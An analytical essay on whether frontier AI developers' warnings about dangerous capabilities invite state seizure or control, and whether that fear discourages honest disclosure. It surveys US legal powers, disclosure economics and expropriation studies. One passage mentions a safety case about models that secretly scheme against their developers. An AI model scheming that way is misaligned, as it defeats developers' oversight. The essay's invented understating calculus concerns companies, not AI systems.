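# Does Warning About Dangerous AI Capabilities Invite State Seizure and Discourage Honest Disclosure?

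## The question and the powers a state can use

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Mythos, to the general public because the model was so good at cyberattacks. It gave the model only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Such an announcement is a warning, which here means a developer's public or private statement that its system has or may soon have a dangerous capability.

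A government that hears a warning about a dangerous AI model can forbid the model's export, classify the research behind it, order the developer to serve the army first, or take the company. "State seizure" covers any such act that takes ownership, control, use, or the right to publish or distribute away from the developer. The term is broad because most of what the US government did or threatened in 2026 left ownership unchanged.

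The worry is that developers who expect seizure will stop warning. That worry is really a chain of five claims:

1. A developer warns that its system is dangerous or soon will be.
2. The warning makes state action against the developer likelier.
3. Developers foresee this.
4. Because they foresee it, they disclose less, whether by vague wording, by keeping results private or by not running the tests.
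5. The public and the state end up knowing less than they otherwise would.

A chill is a fall in honest disclosure caused by fear of the state's response. Whether one exists depends on a chain of claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true. A government may move against a developer for reasons unrelated to a warning, in which case the developer gains nothing by staying silent. Executives may never think about seizure, or may consider it unlikely. They may also fear it and warn anyway, because a statute requires them to, because they want the state to act, or because a reputation for dangerous power helps sell their products. A developer that discloses less leaves the state worse informed only if its warnings were accurate and the state has no testers, informants or spies. If the warnings were exaggerated, hearing fewer of them could be an improvement.

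### The debate over nationalization

On 5 June 2026 David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, made the second claim in a post on X about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the federal government half the ownership of AI companies. Sacks wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Sacks opposed the bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives, and he blamed AI chief executives who had talked up enormous risks without explaining the benefits.

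The warnings that Sacks singled out were about jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted mass job losses and had recently begun to back away from those predictions. The post is therefore evidence about what voters will support when frightened, but much weaker evidence about how an official would respond to learning that a model can break into a bank. The retreat on jobs is also not a clear case of companies being discouraged from speaking, since Ma connects it with their plans to sell shares to the public. Sacks agreed with the alarm about cyberattacks. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes Sacks calling Mythos "at the level of a cyber weapon" in the same interview in which Sacks complained of a moral panic.

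Ben Thompson makes a harsher version of the argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in March 2026. He starts from Amodei's remark at Davos in January that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and takes the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do to a country that holds them. He argues that if AI is comparably powerful, a company that builds it is creating a power base that could one day rival the US military, and no state will let that grow outside its control. Anthropic can therefore accept a subordinate position, leaving decisions about use to Congress and the president, or it can expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. The podcaster Robert Wiblin calls this the most influential version of the case that Anthropic was foolish to resist the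 government.

Thompson's argument, though, depends on the developer defying the state as well as having power. Thompson was responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By Thompson's reasoning, the state would have no cause to destroy a developer that gave the same warnings but accepted the subordinate position. Futurism quoted Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, as similarly telling an industry summit that firms are heading for nationalization if they say they will take everyone's white-collar jobs and also snub the military. These examples show that people in and around the industry can imagine seizure, which is the least that the claim about foresight requires, but they don't show that candour hurts a developer who cooperates.

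Others who hear the warnings want the state to act on them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Ackerman only half believes such forecasts, noting a common suspicion that they are sales talk ahead of share offerings and asking whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. The warning supports the argument for nationalization either way, because a company would be a poor custodian of such a weapon whether or not it was honest. In a follow-up three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) added that the owners should get nothing for their companies and that the state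 could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on military supply, to take them.

Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects equally to outright ownership, which he calls hard nationalization, and to equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships", which he calls soft. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them and fail, while officials who own part of the industry would have to choose the firms and technical approaches themselves. He would meet public concerns with broad taxes or generally applicable rules. Sacks objects more on grounds of liberty than efficiency. He argues that a government that owns AI could use it to watch citizens, shape what they read and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

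Thierer links the latest calls for nationalization to Anthropic's statement about Mythos. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing, and some of the timing doesn't fit. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic in February, before the Mythos announcement, because it wanted to use Claude without restrictions. A state can also want part of an industry simply because the industry is rich. Sanders argued for sharing the financial gains as well as for a federal power to block harmful decisions. President Trump, speaking on the day of Sacks's post, also talked about money. Ma describes preliminary talks on companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes, and reports that Altman had pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025.

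The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-June 2026, offers a different forecast, in which the state gains control of the labs without owning them. It argues that what matters is who holds the models, who may use them and who has the final say on release. It expects Washington to seek visibility first, through reporting and testing. Washington would then make permission conditional, with limits on certain deployments and on releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Next, it would integrate the labs with the military and intelligence agencies, including through classified development and priority access to chips and power. It would formally take over the labs only if all this failed, or in a crisis. The essay calls this process "soft nationalization" and holds that it has already begun. Thierer uses the same phrase for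 partial ownership. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

The same essay makes the most direct argument that warning hurts the developer. A laboratory that calls a model too dangerous for general release has conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The essay's list of events that could push Washington further toward control includes a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, especially if the developer admits that release is unsafe, but also a jump in capability that officials learn about too late. Warning gives officials an admission, but a developer caught hiding a capability gives them proof that they cannot rely on voluntary disclosure.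 Whether warning raises the risk of seizure therefore depends on how long the developer could otherwise have kept the capability hidden.

### The powers, from request to compulsion

American law gives the government at least six ways to act on what a developer tells it. They run roughly from mildest to strongest, though an export control can hurt a company more than a paid contract that the government forces it to accept.

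| Power | What the state takes | Who decides | Review | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Nothing by law; in practice, early access or a delay | The developer | None, since no order exists | None |
| Procurement ban | Government business, and some contractors' business | President or agency head | Federal courts | None |
| Export control | Freedom to supply foreigners without a licence | Commerce Department | Mostly internal; narrow access to courts | None |
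| Secrecy or classification | The right to publish | Officials, or a statute directly | Internal appeal, then courts | Sometimes, for patent secrecy |
| Compelled production | Capacity, and the choice of customers or terms | President or a delegate | Federal courts | The price of the work |
| Taking of property | Ownership | Congress, or the president under a statute | Federal courts, on authority and price | Just compensation |

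A voluntary request is legally weak, but this helps the government in practice because a company has no order to challenge. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models created a voluntary 30-day process for companies to show the government a model before release. The Cairo Review says several executives reportedly now believe officials expect early access, regardless of the order's text.

Procurement bans can affect more than the government's own purchases. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during the Pentagon dispute, he told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. Stratechery pointed out that the law appears to limit this authority to work under government contracts, in which case Amazon could still host Claude for its other customers. The ban came with a six-month transition, according to Lawfare, and Anthropic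 promised to sue. The government was responding to a refusal by Anthropic, not to a warning.

An export control requires a company to get a licence before sharing goods, software or technical knowledge with foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single named company through an "is-informed" letter, without writing a general rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the statute under which companies normally challenge agencies in court, so a company is left mainly with constitutional claims and whatever appeal the department allows. The company keeps its property but loses customers, and courts rarely treat that kind of loss as a taking that requires payment. A warning matters a good deal here because a developer's statement that its model is a capable cyberweapon is close to the finding an export official would want to make.

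Ordinary classification does not normally cover a private company's own research. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, covered information that the government owns, produces or controls. Two statutes go further. One allows secrecy orders on inventions described in patent applications and lets inventors claim compensation. The other makes certain nuclear information secret, whoever produces it. No comparable statute covers AI research as such. A developer can also agree to secrecy by contract, when it accepts classified work or shares results under classified terms.

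### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. Congress passed it for the Korean War with seven titles. Three survive, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them. Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions.

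These titles differ greatly in force. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the information-gathering power in Title VII to require developers to report on training, safety tests and model weights. That order, since rescinded, required only information. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 most likely rested on Title I, which contains the power to compel.

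Title I lets the government require a developer to fill defence orders before its other orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. Title I also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but rarely used it in between, and courts have hardly tested it. Experts told the Associated Press that using the Act to override a developer's limits on its model would be unprecedented.

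Much depends on what the government orders. If it demands Claude without the contractual limits on use, it can argue that the model is the same and only the terms have changed. Anthropic can answer that the limits are part of the product and that it sells no version without them. The regulations give each side some support. By default, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

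An order to retrain the model would have a weaker legal basis. A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly require companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. Courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government relied there on a general statute about court orders, so it would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, but a judge might still balk at forcing a company to build something at odds with its own product. Retraining also raises the free-speech question, which no court has settled, of whether a developer's choices about how its model behaves are its own expression.

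A company that refuses a valid order risks criminal penalties, so a developer would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might get within days. Rozenshtein adds that the government may never need to win in court, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour. This matters more for disclosure than the details of the statute, since executives respond to what they think the government might do, even if a court would later forbid it.

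The Act imposes some conditions. The Congressional Research Service lists two findings under Title I: that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Scarcity is an odd test for a model, because anyone with the weights can copy it almost for free, though the chips that run it are scarce. A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, declared disasters and public health emergencies. A developer's warning could then matter more than it does now, because it could help justify declaring an emergency.

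In December 2025, Congress moved the expiry date for most of the Act from January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The administration was still turning to the Act in October, when it planned to use it to raise gas and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

Bell records in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* that the 1950 Act let the president requisition equipment and supplies as well as direct their production. None of the three surviving titles contains a general power to requisition, and this undercuts Ackerman's plan. The government can still use the Act to make a developer work for it, on its terms, for pay, but the Act is poorly suited to taking the developer's shares, especially without compensation.

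### Youngstown and the Takings Clause

The leading case on whether a president could take an AI company without such a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with the Korean War under way and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no statute authorizing the seizure and relied on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against the government 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither.

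Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president has the most power when acting with congressional authorization and the least when acting against the will of Congress. Where Congress has said nothing, the outcome is uncertain and depends on circumstances. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes. The government had a statutory route in 1952, the requisition power of the Defense Production Act, but told the Court that it was too cumbersome for the crisis.

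A president who seized a frontier developer by decree would face a similar argument, that Congress wrote a detailed statute for directing industry and let its requisition power lapse. The president's lawyers might then turn to a provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, which lets the government take possession of a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote that provision for "articles or materials", and it is very uncertain whether it reaches a company that serves a model over the internet. *Youngstown* does not stop Congress from authorizing a seizure. If Congress passed a bill like Sanders's, the dispute would be about how much the government must pay rather than whether it had the authority to act.

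The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which usually means fair market value. Courts read "public use" broadly, and the clause covers shares, patents and copyrights as well as land. Ackerman's confiscation without payment would conflict with the clause even if Congress authorized it.

### How cheaply could the government buy control?

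Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government might be able to take over a frontier developer without paying anything like full value. The apparently high cost of paying fair value is a common reason for thinking nationalization far-fetched. Porcaro starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares, all of one class, trading at $2 each. Taking the whole company would cost $200 million, but with 51 million shares, which cost $102 million, the government could appoint the board and dismiss the executives.

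In that example, voting power is proportional to ownership, so half the control costs about half the price of the company. Many technology companies have separated voting power from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but controls 61 percent of its votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of the stock but can appoint every director.

Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, has gone further than either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will hold a single Class T share, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the voting power. According to the filing, neither share carries any claim on the company's economic value. Buying 51 percent of Anthropic at its target valuation of $1.4 trillion would cost about $714 billion, but whoever held the T and F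 shares would control the company without owning any of that value.

Porcaro does not think a court would value the two shares at zero, since control of Anthropic clearly has some value, but the compensation could be far below $1.4 trillion. An old rule of takings law also favors a lower sum, because courts consider what the owner lost rather than what the taker gained. A trust with no financial interest in the company would find it hard to put a large figure on its loss.

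Shareholders could invoke *Youngstown* and argue that the president needed approval from Congress. They could also dispute the price, since buyers of whole companies normally pay a premium for control. Ordinary investors, whose shares the government had not touched, could argue that it had effectively taken those too. That claim is strong if the government shuts the company down and much weaker if it runs the business much as before. Anthropic's legal form weakens it further, because a public benefit corporation may pursue its stated purpose at the expense of profit, and the filing warns investors that the trust may act against their economic interests. Taking two control shares and nothing else would also be new, and judges might distrust it for that reason alone.

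Even a lawful seizure could fail, because engineers can resign and the government cannot requisition them. Porcaro considers the scenario unlikely in the near term. The motives he imagines include a company nearing an especially dangerous technology, a new war, or just bad relations with the administration. He also notes that Anthropic's filing, which lists risks from computing costs to human extinction, may not mention seizure by the US government. If it doesn't, that is slight evidence against the claim that developers foresee seizure. Companies selling shares must disclose the risks they consider material, so the omission would mean that Anthropic's lawyers either thought seizure was a remote risk or saw no advantage in mentioning it.

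## Why a developer might understate what its model can do

A developer that foresees state seizure must still judge whether a less alarming report would protect it. Officials learn about a model partly from private briefings and partly from its system card, the document a developer publishes with the model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. A developer understates a model's capability when it reports less than it believes the model has, which it can do without making a false statement.

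For a company that weighs only expected gains and losses, understating pays when

(pH − pL) × L > B + q × F

- pH is the chance that the state acts against the developer after a high report.
- pL is the chance that it acts after a low report.
- L is what the developer loses from that action, minus any compensation.
- B is the benefit of honesty, such as customers' trust or the early repair of flaws that the model has found.
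- q is the chance that someone discovers the understatement.
- F is what the developer loses if that happens.

The left side is the loss a developer avoids by understating what its model can do. It uses the difference between the chances of state action with and without a low report, because a developer may face state action whatever it reports. The Pentagon, for example, threatened Anthropic for refusing to lift its limits on Claude, and a system card reporting weaker capabilities would not have prevented that.

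In an invented example, the chance of state action is 10 percent if a developer reports high capabilities and 4 percent if it reports low ones, and the action would cost the developer $30 billion. Reporting honestly is worth $0.5 billion to the developer. If it understates, it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, which would cost it $5 billion. Understating then leaves the developer $0.3 billion better off on average, but small changes to these figures would reverse the result.

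| Case (invented figures) | Gain from understating | Cost of understating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6% × $30bn = $1.8bn | $0.5bn + 20% × $5bn = $1.5bn | Understate |
| Chance of discovery rises to 30% | $1.8bn | $0.5bn + 30% × $5bn = $2.0bn | Report honestly |
| Gap between pH and pL halves | 3% × $30bn = $0.9bn | $1.5bn | Report honestly |

With the other figures unchanged, understating no longer benefits the developer once the chance of discovery exceeds 26 percent, or once the gap between pH and pL falls below 5 percentage points. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer. The rule can help predict whether a new policy would encourage or discourage understating, but it isn't evidence that a particular company is hiding something.

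L depends heavily on which power the state uses. The $30 billion in the example is about 2 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic is seeking. A short delay to foreign sales might cost much less than $30 billion, while a takeover at a low price would cost far more. A leniency scheme for companies that report themselves would lower L for the honest ones. B is also hard to estimate, because some developers may profit from sounding dangerous, which gives them a reason not to understate.

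The chance of discovery depends on how the developer understates what its model can do. An employee, an outside tester or an ordinary user can contradict a false number in a system card, but a test that nobody ran leaves little to find. F includes more than fines, since a developer caught hiding a capability may bring on the seizure it was trying to avoid. The Cairo Review's point about capabilities that officials learn of too late is relevant to this risk.

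### Silence as an admission

The rule treats pL as a fixed number, but officials will discount what developers tell them because they know developers have a reason to understate. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom concluded that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, this kind of skepticism leads them to disclose even mediocre quality, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

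The same reasoning applies to dangerous models. Suppose many developers have models with danger scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each can publish its true score or say nothing, and each wants officials to think its score is low. If officials assumed that silent developers scored 50, the average, every developer below 50 would publish to prove its model was safer. The remaining silent developers would average 75, so those below 75 would publish too, and the next average would be 87.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until officials assume that any silent developer scores 100, so a developer can't protect itself by keeping quiet.

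Unravelling requires that publishing doesn't harm the developer, that nobody can fake a score, and that everyone knows each developer has one. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure does harm the developer. Suppose that publishing hurts a developer as much as 10 extra points of suspicion would, perhaps because the details help rivals or attackers. Developers scoring above 80 then stay silent, and officials treat them all as 90, the average of that group. A developer at 75 still publishes, since 75 plus 10 is less than 90, but a developer at 85 stays silent, since 85 plus 10 is more. Moderate harm from disclosure therefore leads developers to hide only the most dangerous models.

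Ronald Dye found a different obstacle in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether a firm has any information to disclose, so a firm with bad news can pass for one that knows nothing. In the same imaginary world, with free disclosure, suppose that half the developers have never measured their scores. Officials can no longer assume the worst about a silent developer, because it may not know its score. Every developer that knows its score is above about 59 then stays silent, and officials treat silent developers as if they had scored 59. This cut-off rises as testing becomes more common, so fewer developers can hide a high score. If only one developer in ten were untested, it would be about 76.

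In Dye's theory, chance decides whether a firm has the information, but a developer chooses which tests to run. If testing were free and perfectly secret, a developer would want to test everything, publish the reassuring results and withhold the rest. Not testing becomes attractive when knowing the results creates liability. An employee can leak a bad result, a court can demand it, and a statute can require the developer to report it. A developer with no result avoids all of this and can truthfully say that it knows of no danger.

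A developer can stay ignorant of some abilities more easily than others. A company that sells a coding assistant will find out whether the model can spot flaws in software, because customers pay for that and will notice if it can't. The company can go much longer without checking whether the same model could help someone culture a virus.

### Rivals who hear the warning

Competitors' reactions to public warnings give developers a reason to stay silent that has nothing to do with the state. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two laboratories. One may find verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous, and it also knows privately whether its research is well advanced. Publishing a warning has a downside for that laboratory but lets defenders patch the affected software. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research.

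In Ding's model, a warning proves only that the danger exists. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find danger, so a rival also learns something about how far ahead the laboratory may be. Advanced laboratories have a larger lead to lose if the rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. If it always did so, too few advanced laboratories would issue warnings for speeding up to be worthwhile.

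The example combines the problems that Verrecchia and Dye identified. Warning has a downside for the laboratory, and laboratories with no evidence of danger also stay silent. Only a fifth of Ding's laboratories have such evidence. From Ding's figures, about one silent laboratory in six is withholding it, and an outsider cannot tell which.

This model doesn't include a government, but its structure suggests what might happen with one. If an advanced developer would lose more from seizure than a mediocre one, the most capable developers would again have the most reason to keep quiet. The effect could be stronger than with a rival. Proof of danger makes Ding's rival somewhat more reluctant to race ahead, since an accident would harm it too, but it would make a government more inclined to intervene.

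Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets a laboratory alert defenders without the rival seeing, though it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning. With this channel, the share of advanced laboratories that report, publicly or confidentially, rises from 18 to 31 percent, and the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. The benefit depends on who can read the messages. A private message to a software project's maintainers hides the finding from rivals and perhaps from the state, while a confidential report to a government agency hides it only from rivals.

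In Ding's model, a larger reward for warnings brings out more of them but also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one by racing. Beyond a certain point, the extra racing does more harm than the extra warnings do good. Without any reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident, because a laboratory that shares in the damage would accept the disadvantage of warning only if doing so reduced that risk. Ding chose the model's numbers for illustration, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size.

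A rival may also refuse to believe the warning. Ding cites Sam Altman's description of Anthropic's Mythos announcement as "fear-based marketing". *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* treats such suspicion as a neglected reason for delay in dealing with catastrophic risks. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private early-warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

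The paper describes what it calls a hysteresis trap, hysteresis being the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act, and even a compelling warning doesn't lead the laboratories to act together. The paper also finds that a laboratory can destroy trust in shared evidence if it shares only evidence that makes the danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. This is a problem for a developer with a long lead, whose warnings may matter most but whose rivals are least able to check them.

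The paper also scores early warnings with a simplified procedure based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about models that secretly scheme against their developers. It has limited bearing on seizure, though, because it covers two laboratories and no state, and the distortion it examines is exaggeration. Disbelief could affect the decision rule in either direction. A warning that nobody acts on brings few safety benefits, which lowers B and makes understating more attractive. If officials are equally sceptical, the warning is also less likely to provoke them, which lowers pH and has the opposite effect.

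### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A government that wanted honest reports could promise not to use them against the developers that make them. If developers believed this promise, the gap between pH and pL would close and understating would gain them nothing. But the government would have the strongest reason to break its promise just after receiving an alarming report.

Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed a problem of this kind in a 1985 paper on the ratchet effect. A planner sets terms for a firm over two periods, and only the firm knows how productive it is. If output is high in the first period, the planner infers that the firm is productive and sets tougher terms for the second. A productive firm anticipates this and produces less than it could. Suppose a factory can make 100 machines a year and has a target of 80. If it makes 100 to earn a bonus,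 next year's target will be 100 and the bonus will disappear, so the manager makes 82.

The planner would often do better by committing in advance to ignore what the first year reveals, but once that year is over, the planner has a reason to use the information. A planner who can't make that commitment must either reward the productive firm generously at the start or accept that productive and unproductive firms will look alike for a while.

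AI developers are in a similar position because they release models repeatedly. Officials can use a report about one model to decide which company to watch and which controls to have ready for the next model. The analogy is imperfect because a planner wants more output, while a government may want less of it, or want it only for its own use. But in both cases the firm is worse off later for what it revealed earlier, and the other party can't easily promise not to use that information.

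Oil companies have long dealt with government promises not to seize their assets. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, studies nationalizations worldwide from 1960 to 2002. In its model, a government can't commit to leaving a foreign oil company alone, and the company can't commit to paying high taxes. Nationalization is inefficient, but it still happens when oil prices are high. The data fit the model, with governments more likely to nationalize when prices are high and political institutions are weak. For AI, a jump in a model's military or commercial value would have the same effect as a jump in the oil price. Officials who promised not to seize AI models when they were merely useful would be most tempted to break that promise when a model became powerful enough to be worth taking.

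Companies can sometimes protect themselves by giving the government a reason to keep its word. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* points out that the largest oil companies often invest where the government could later go back on the deal. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez explain this partly by delay. If a company postpones part of its investment, production and tax payments, the government loses future revenue by breaking the agreement, so the deal can hold without a court to enforce it. The researchers tested this idea on these oil companies' assets that began production between 1974 and 1999.

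A developer could disclose in stages, giving officials a fuller account of its next model only if they had treated the last report fairly. It could do this only while reporting was voluntary. A legal duty to report would remove that leverage but also make understating riskier, so its net effect on honesty would depend on how well the government enforced it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem between countries. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI and wants another state to believe that it will not use this advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. Only the first state knows whether that is true. The paper adapts games that the political scientist James Fearon developed in 1997 to study how a state can show its willingness to fight, and uses them to study how a state could show restraint. A restrained state and a predatory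 one would both promise good behaviour, so the other state learns little from a promise alone. Fearon argued that signals persuade when the sender gives something up to send them or would lose something by going back on them.

Officials can go back on a reassuring letter more easily than on a statute that limits what they may do with a developer's report and lets the developer enforce that limit in court. Congress could still repeal the statute, and a new administration might interpret it narrowly. American law protects developers much better against outright takeover than against export controls, so they have more reason to doubt an official's assurances about export controls than about takeover.

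### What firms in other industries have concealed

Economists have tested whether companies hide information when they fear the state, mostly in industries far from AI. Durnev and Guriev (2008), in *The Resource Curse*, start from a model in which the government takes a share of a firm's profit that rises in proportion to the profit it observes. A firm that reveals twice the profit loses four times as much money. But the firm also needs outside investors, who pay more for its shares if they can see that it is profitable, so it has to weigh a higher share price against a larger loss to the government.

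To test this, Durnev and Guriev studied 72 industries in 51 countries from 1990 to 2005. To identify industries whose profits were easy to seize, they measured how strongly each industry's value moved with the price of oil, reasoning that a government can more easily seize profits that come from luck than profits that depend on skill. They used American companies for this measure so that concealment elsewhere would not distort it. They combined it with an index of how predatory each country's government was, based on factors such as corruption, the rule of law and the risk of expropriation. They measured concealment using the quality of reported earnings, signs of insider information in share trading, and how much share prices reflected news about individual firms.

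Oil-dependent industries were less transparent when oil prices were high and property rights were weak. The study compares industries within the same country and accounts for lasting differences between industries and worldwide changes from year to year, which makes some other explanations unlikely. Oil and gas firms were also more opaque than other firms in 26 of 31 countries, and the difference tended to be larger where governments were more predatory (correlation 0.42). *Resource Curse*, a later version covering more than 16,000 firms in 84 countries, found that companies prone to expropriation were less transparent in countries with insecure property rights.

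How much of this applies to AI depends on how closely a frontier developer resembles an oil field. Durnev and Guriev cite high-technology firms as hard to expropriate because their value lies in people who can leave. Model weights and data centres can't leave, so an AI developer probably falls somewhere in between. The United States is also unlike the countries that account for the result, and Durnev and Guriev excluded it from their main tests because they had used it to measure the industries. Their finding about prices may be more relevant than their finding about countries, since the sums at stake in AI have grown very quickly.

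In their model, firms that need more outside money also disclose more, and predation has less effect on their openness. Frontier developers need exceptional amounts of capital. If doubts about a company's candour made investors pay 1 percent less in a $60 billion share sale, the company would lose $0.6 billion. Adding that amount to B in the invented example would be enough to make honesty the better choice. But investors mainly want evidence of commercial ability, so a developer could advertise its model's programming skill while saying little about what the same skill means for cyberattacks.

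Yukos, once Russia's largest and most transparent oil company, shows why firms might connect openness with seizure. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, disclosed his stake and brought well-regarded foreigners onto the board, and the company's market value rose fifteenfold in less than four years. The government then seized the company and imprisoned Khodorkovsky. The official charges concerned tax fraud, but Durnev and Guriev report a widespread belief that the real causes were his political ambitions and the firm's openness about its value. They also cite work by Goriaev and Sonin showing that the attacks on Yukos hurt the share prices of transparent Russian companies more than those of less transparent ones. It is hard to say whether the state was responding to candour or to defiance. The same is true in the case of Anthropic, which was unusually vocal about danger and unusually defiant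 towards the Pentagon.

A company that discloses little might be hiding information from competitors or prosecutors rather than from the state. A study that Kuppuswamy (2012) wrote with Paul Healy and George Serafeim and submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission tries to separate these motives. It covers 32 oil and gas producers operating in 66 countries and compares what the same company discloses about its business in different countries. Companies disclosed less about their profits, costs and reserves in countries that had nationalized more oil companies in the past. Past nationalizations made no difference to what they disclosed about taxes and royalties. The host government already knew those figures because it had received the money, so the companies had nothing to gain by hiding them from it.

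That comparison suggests that fear of seizure would mainly discourage AI developers from disclosing what the state can't learn for itself. If government testers can examine a model before release, a developer gains little by leaving a result out of its system card. It still has an incentive to hide what testers rarely see, such as early results from unfinished models or a forecast of what the next one will do. The study is limited, though, because corrupt countries are more likely to nationalize and, as the three researchers acknowledge, past nationalizations are an imperfect measure of the risk of expropriation.

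Other studies examine whether openness attracts officials. In a study of more than 70,000 firms in 121 countries, *The Dark Side of Disclosure* found that audited firms had slightly less trouble raising money than unaudited ones but met significantly more obstacles from corruption. On balance, voluntary disclosure was associated with slower growth, which the paper attributes largely to the many developing countries in the sample. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* (2017) also describes a link between audited accounts and corruption, and reports that the harm from transparency depends on the quality of a country's institutions. Durnev, Errunza and Molchanov (2009), in *Property Rights Protection, Corporate Transparency, and Growth*, argue that in countries with insecure property rights, some firms choose to be less transparent than they otherwise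 would.

These studies support the second claim in the chain, that disclosure can make state action more likely, and the evidence is strongest where courts are weak. But an official seeking a bribe is only loosely comparable to a government issuing an export-control order, and audited firms may differ from unaudited ones in other ways that attract officials.

Firms can also respond by changing what they own. Caprio, Faccio and McConnell (2013), in *Sheltering Corporate Assets from Political Extraction*, expected firms to keep less of their wealth in cash and other liquid assets where politicians were more likely to extract it. Across more than 30,000 firms in 109 countries, liquid holdings were lower where measured corruption was higher. This is a correlation, and it concerns assets rather than information. An AI developer might similarly move computers or staff abroad, or divide control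 as Anthropic has done with its special shares, though developers have other reasons for such choices.

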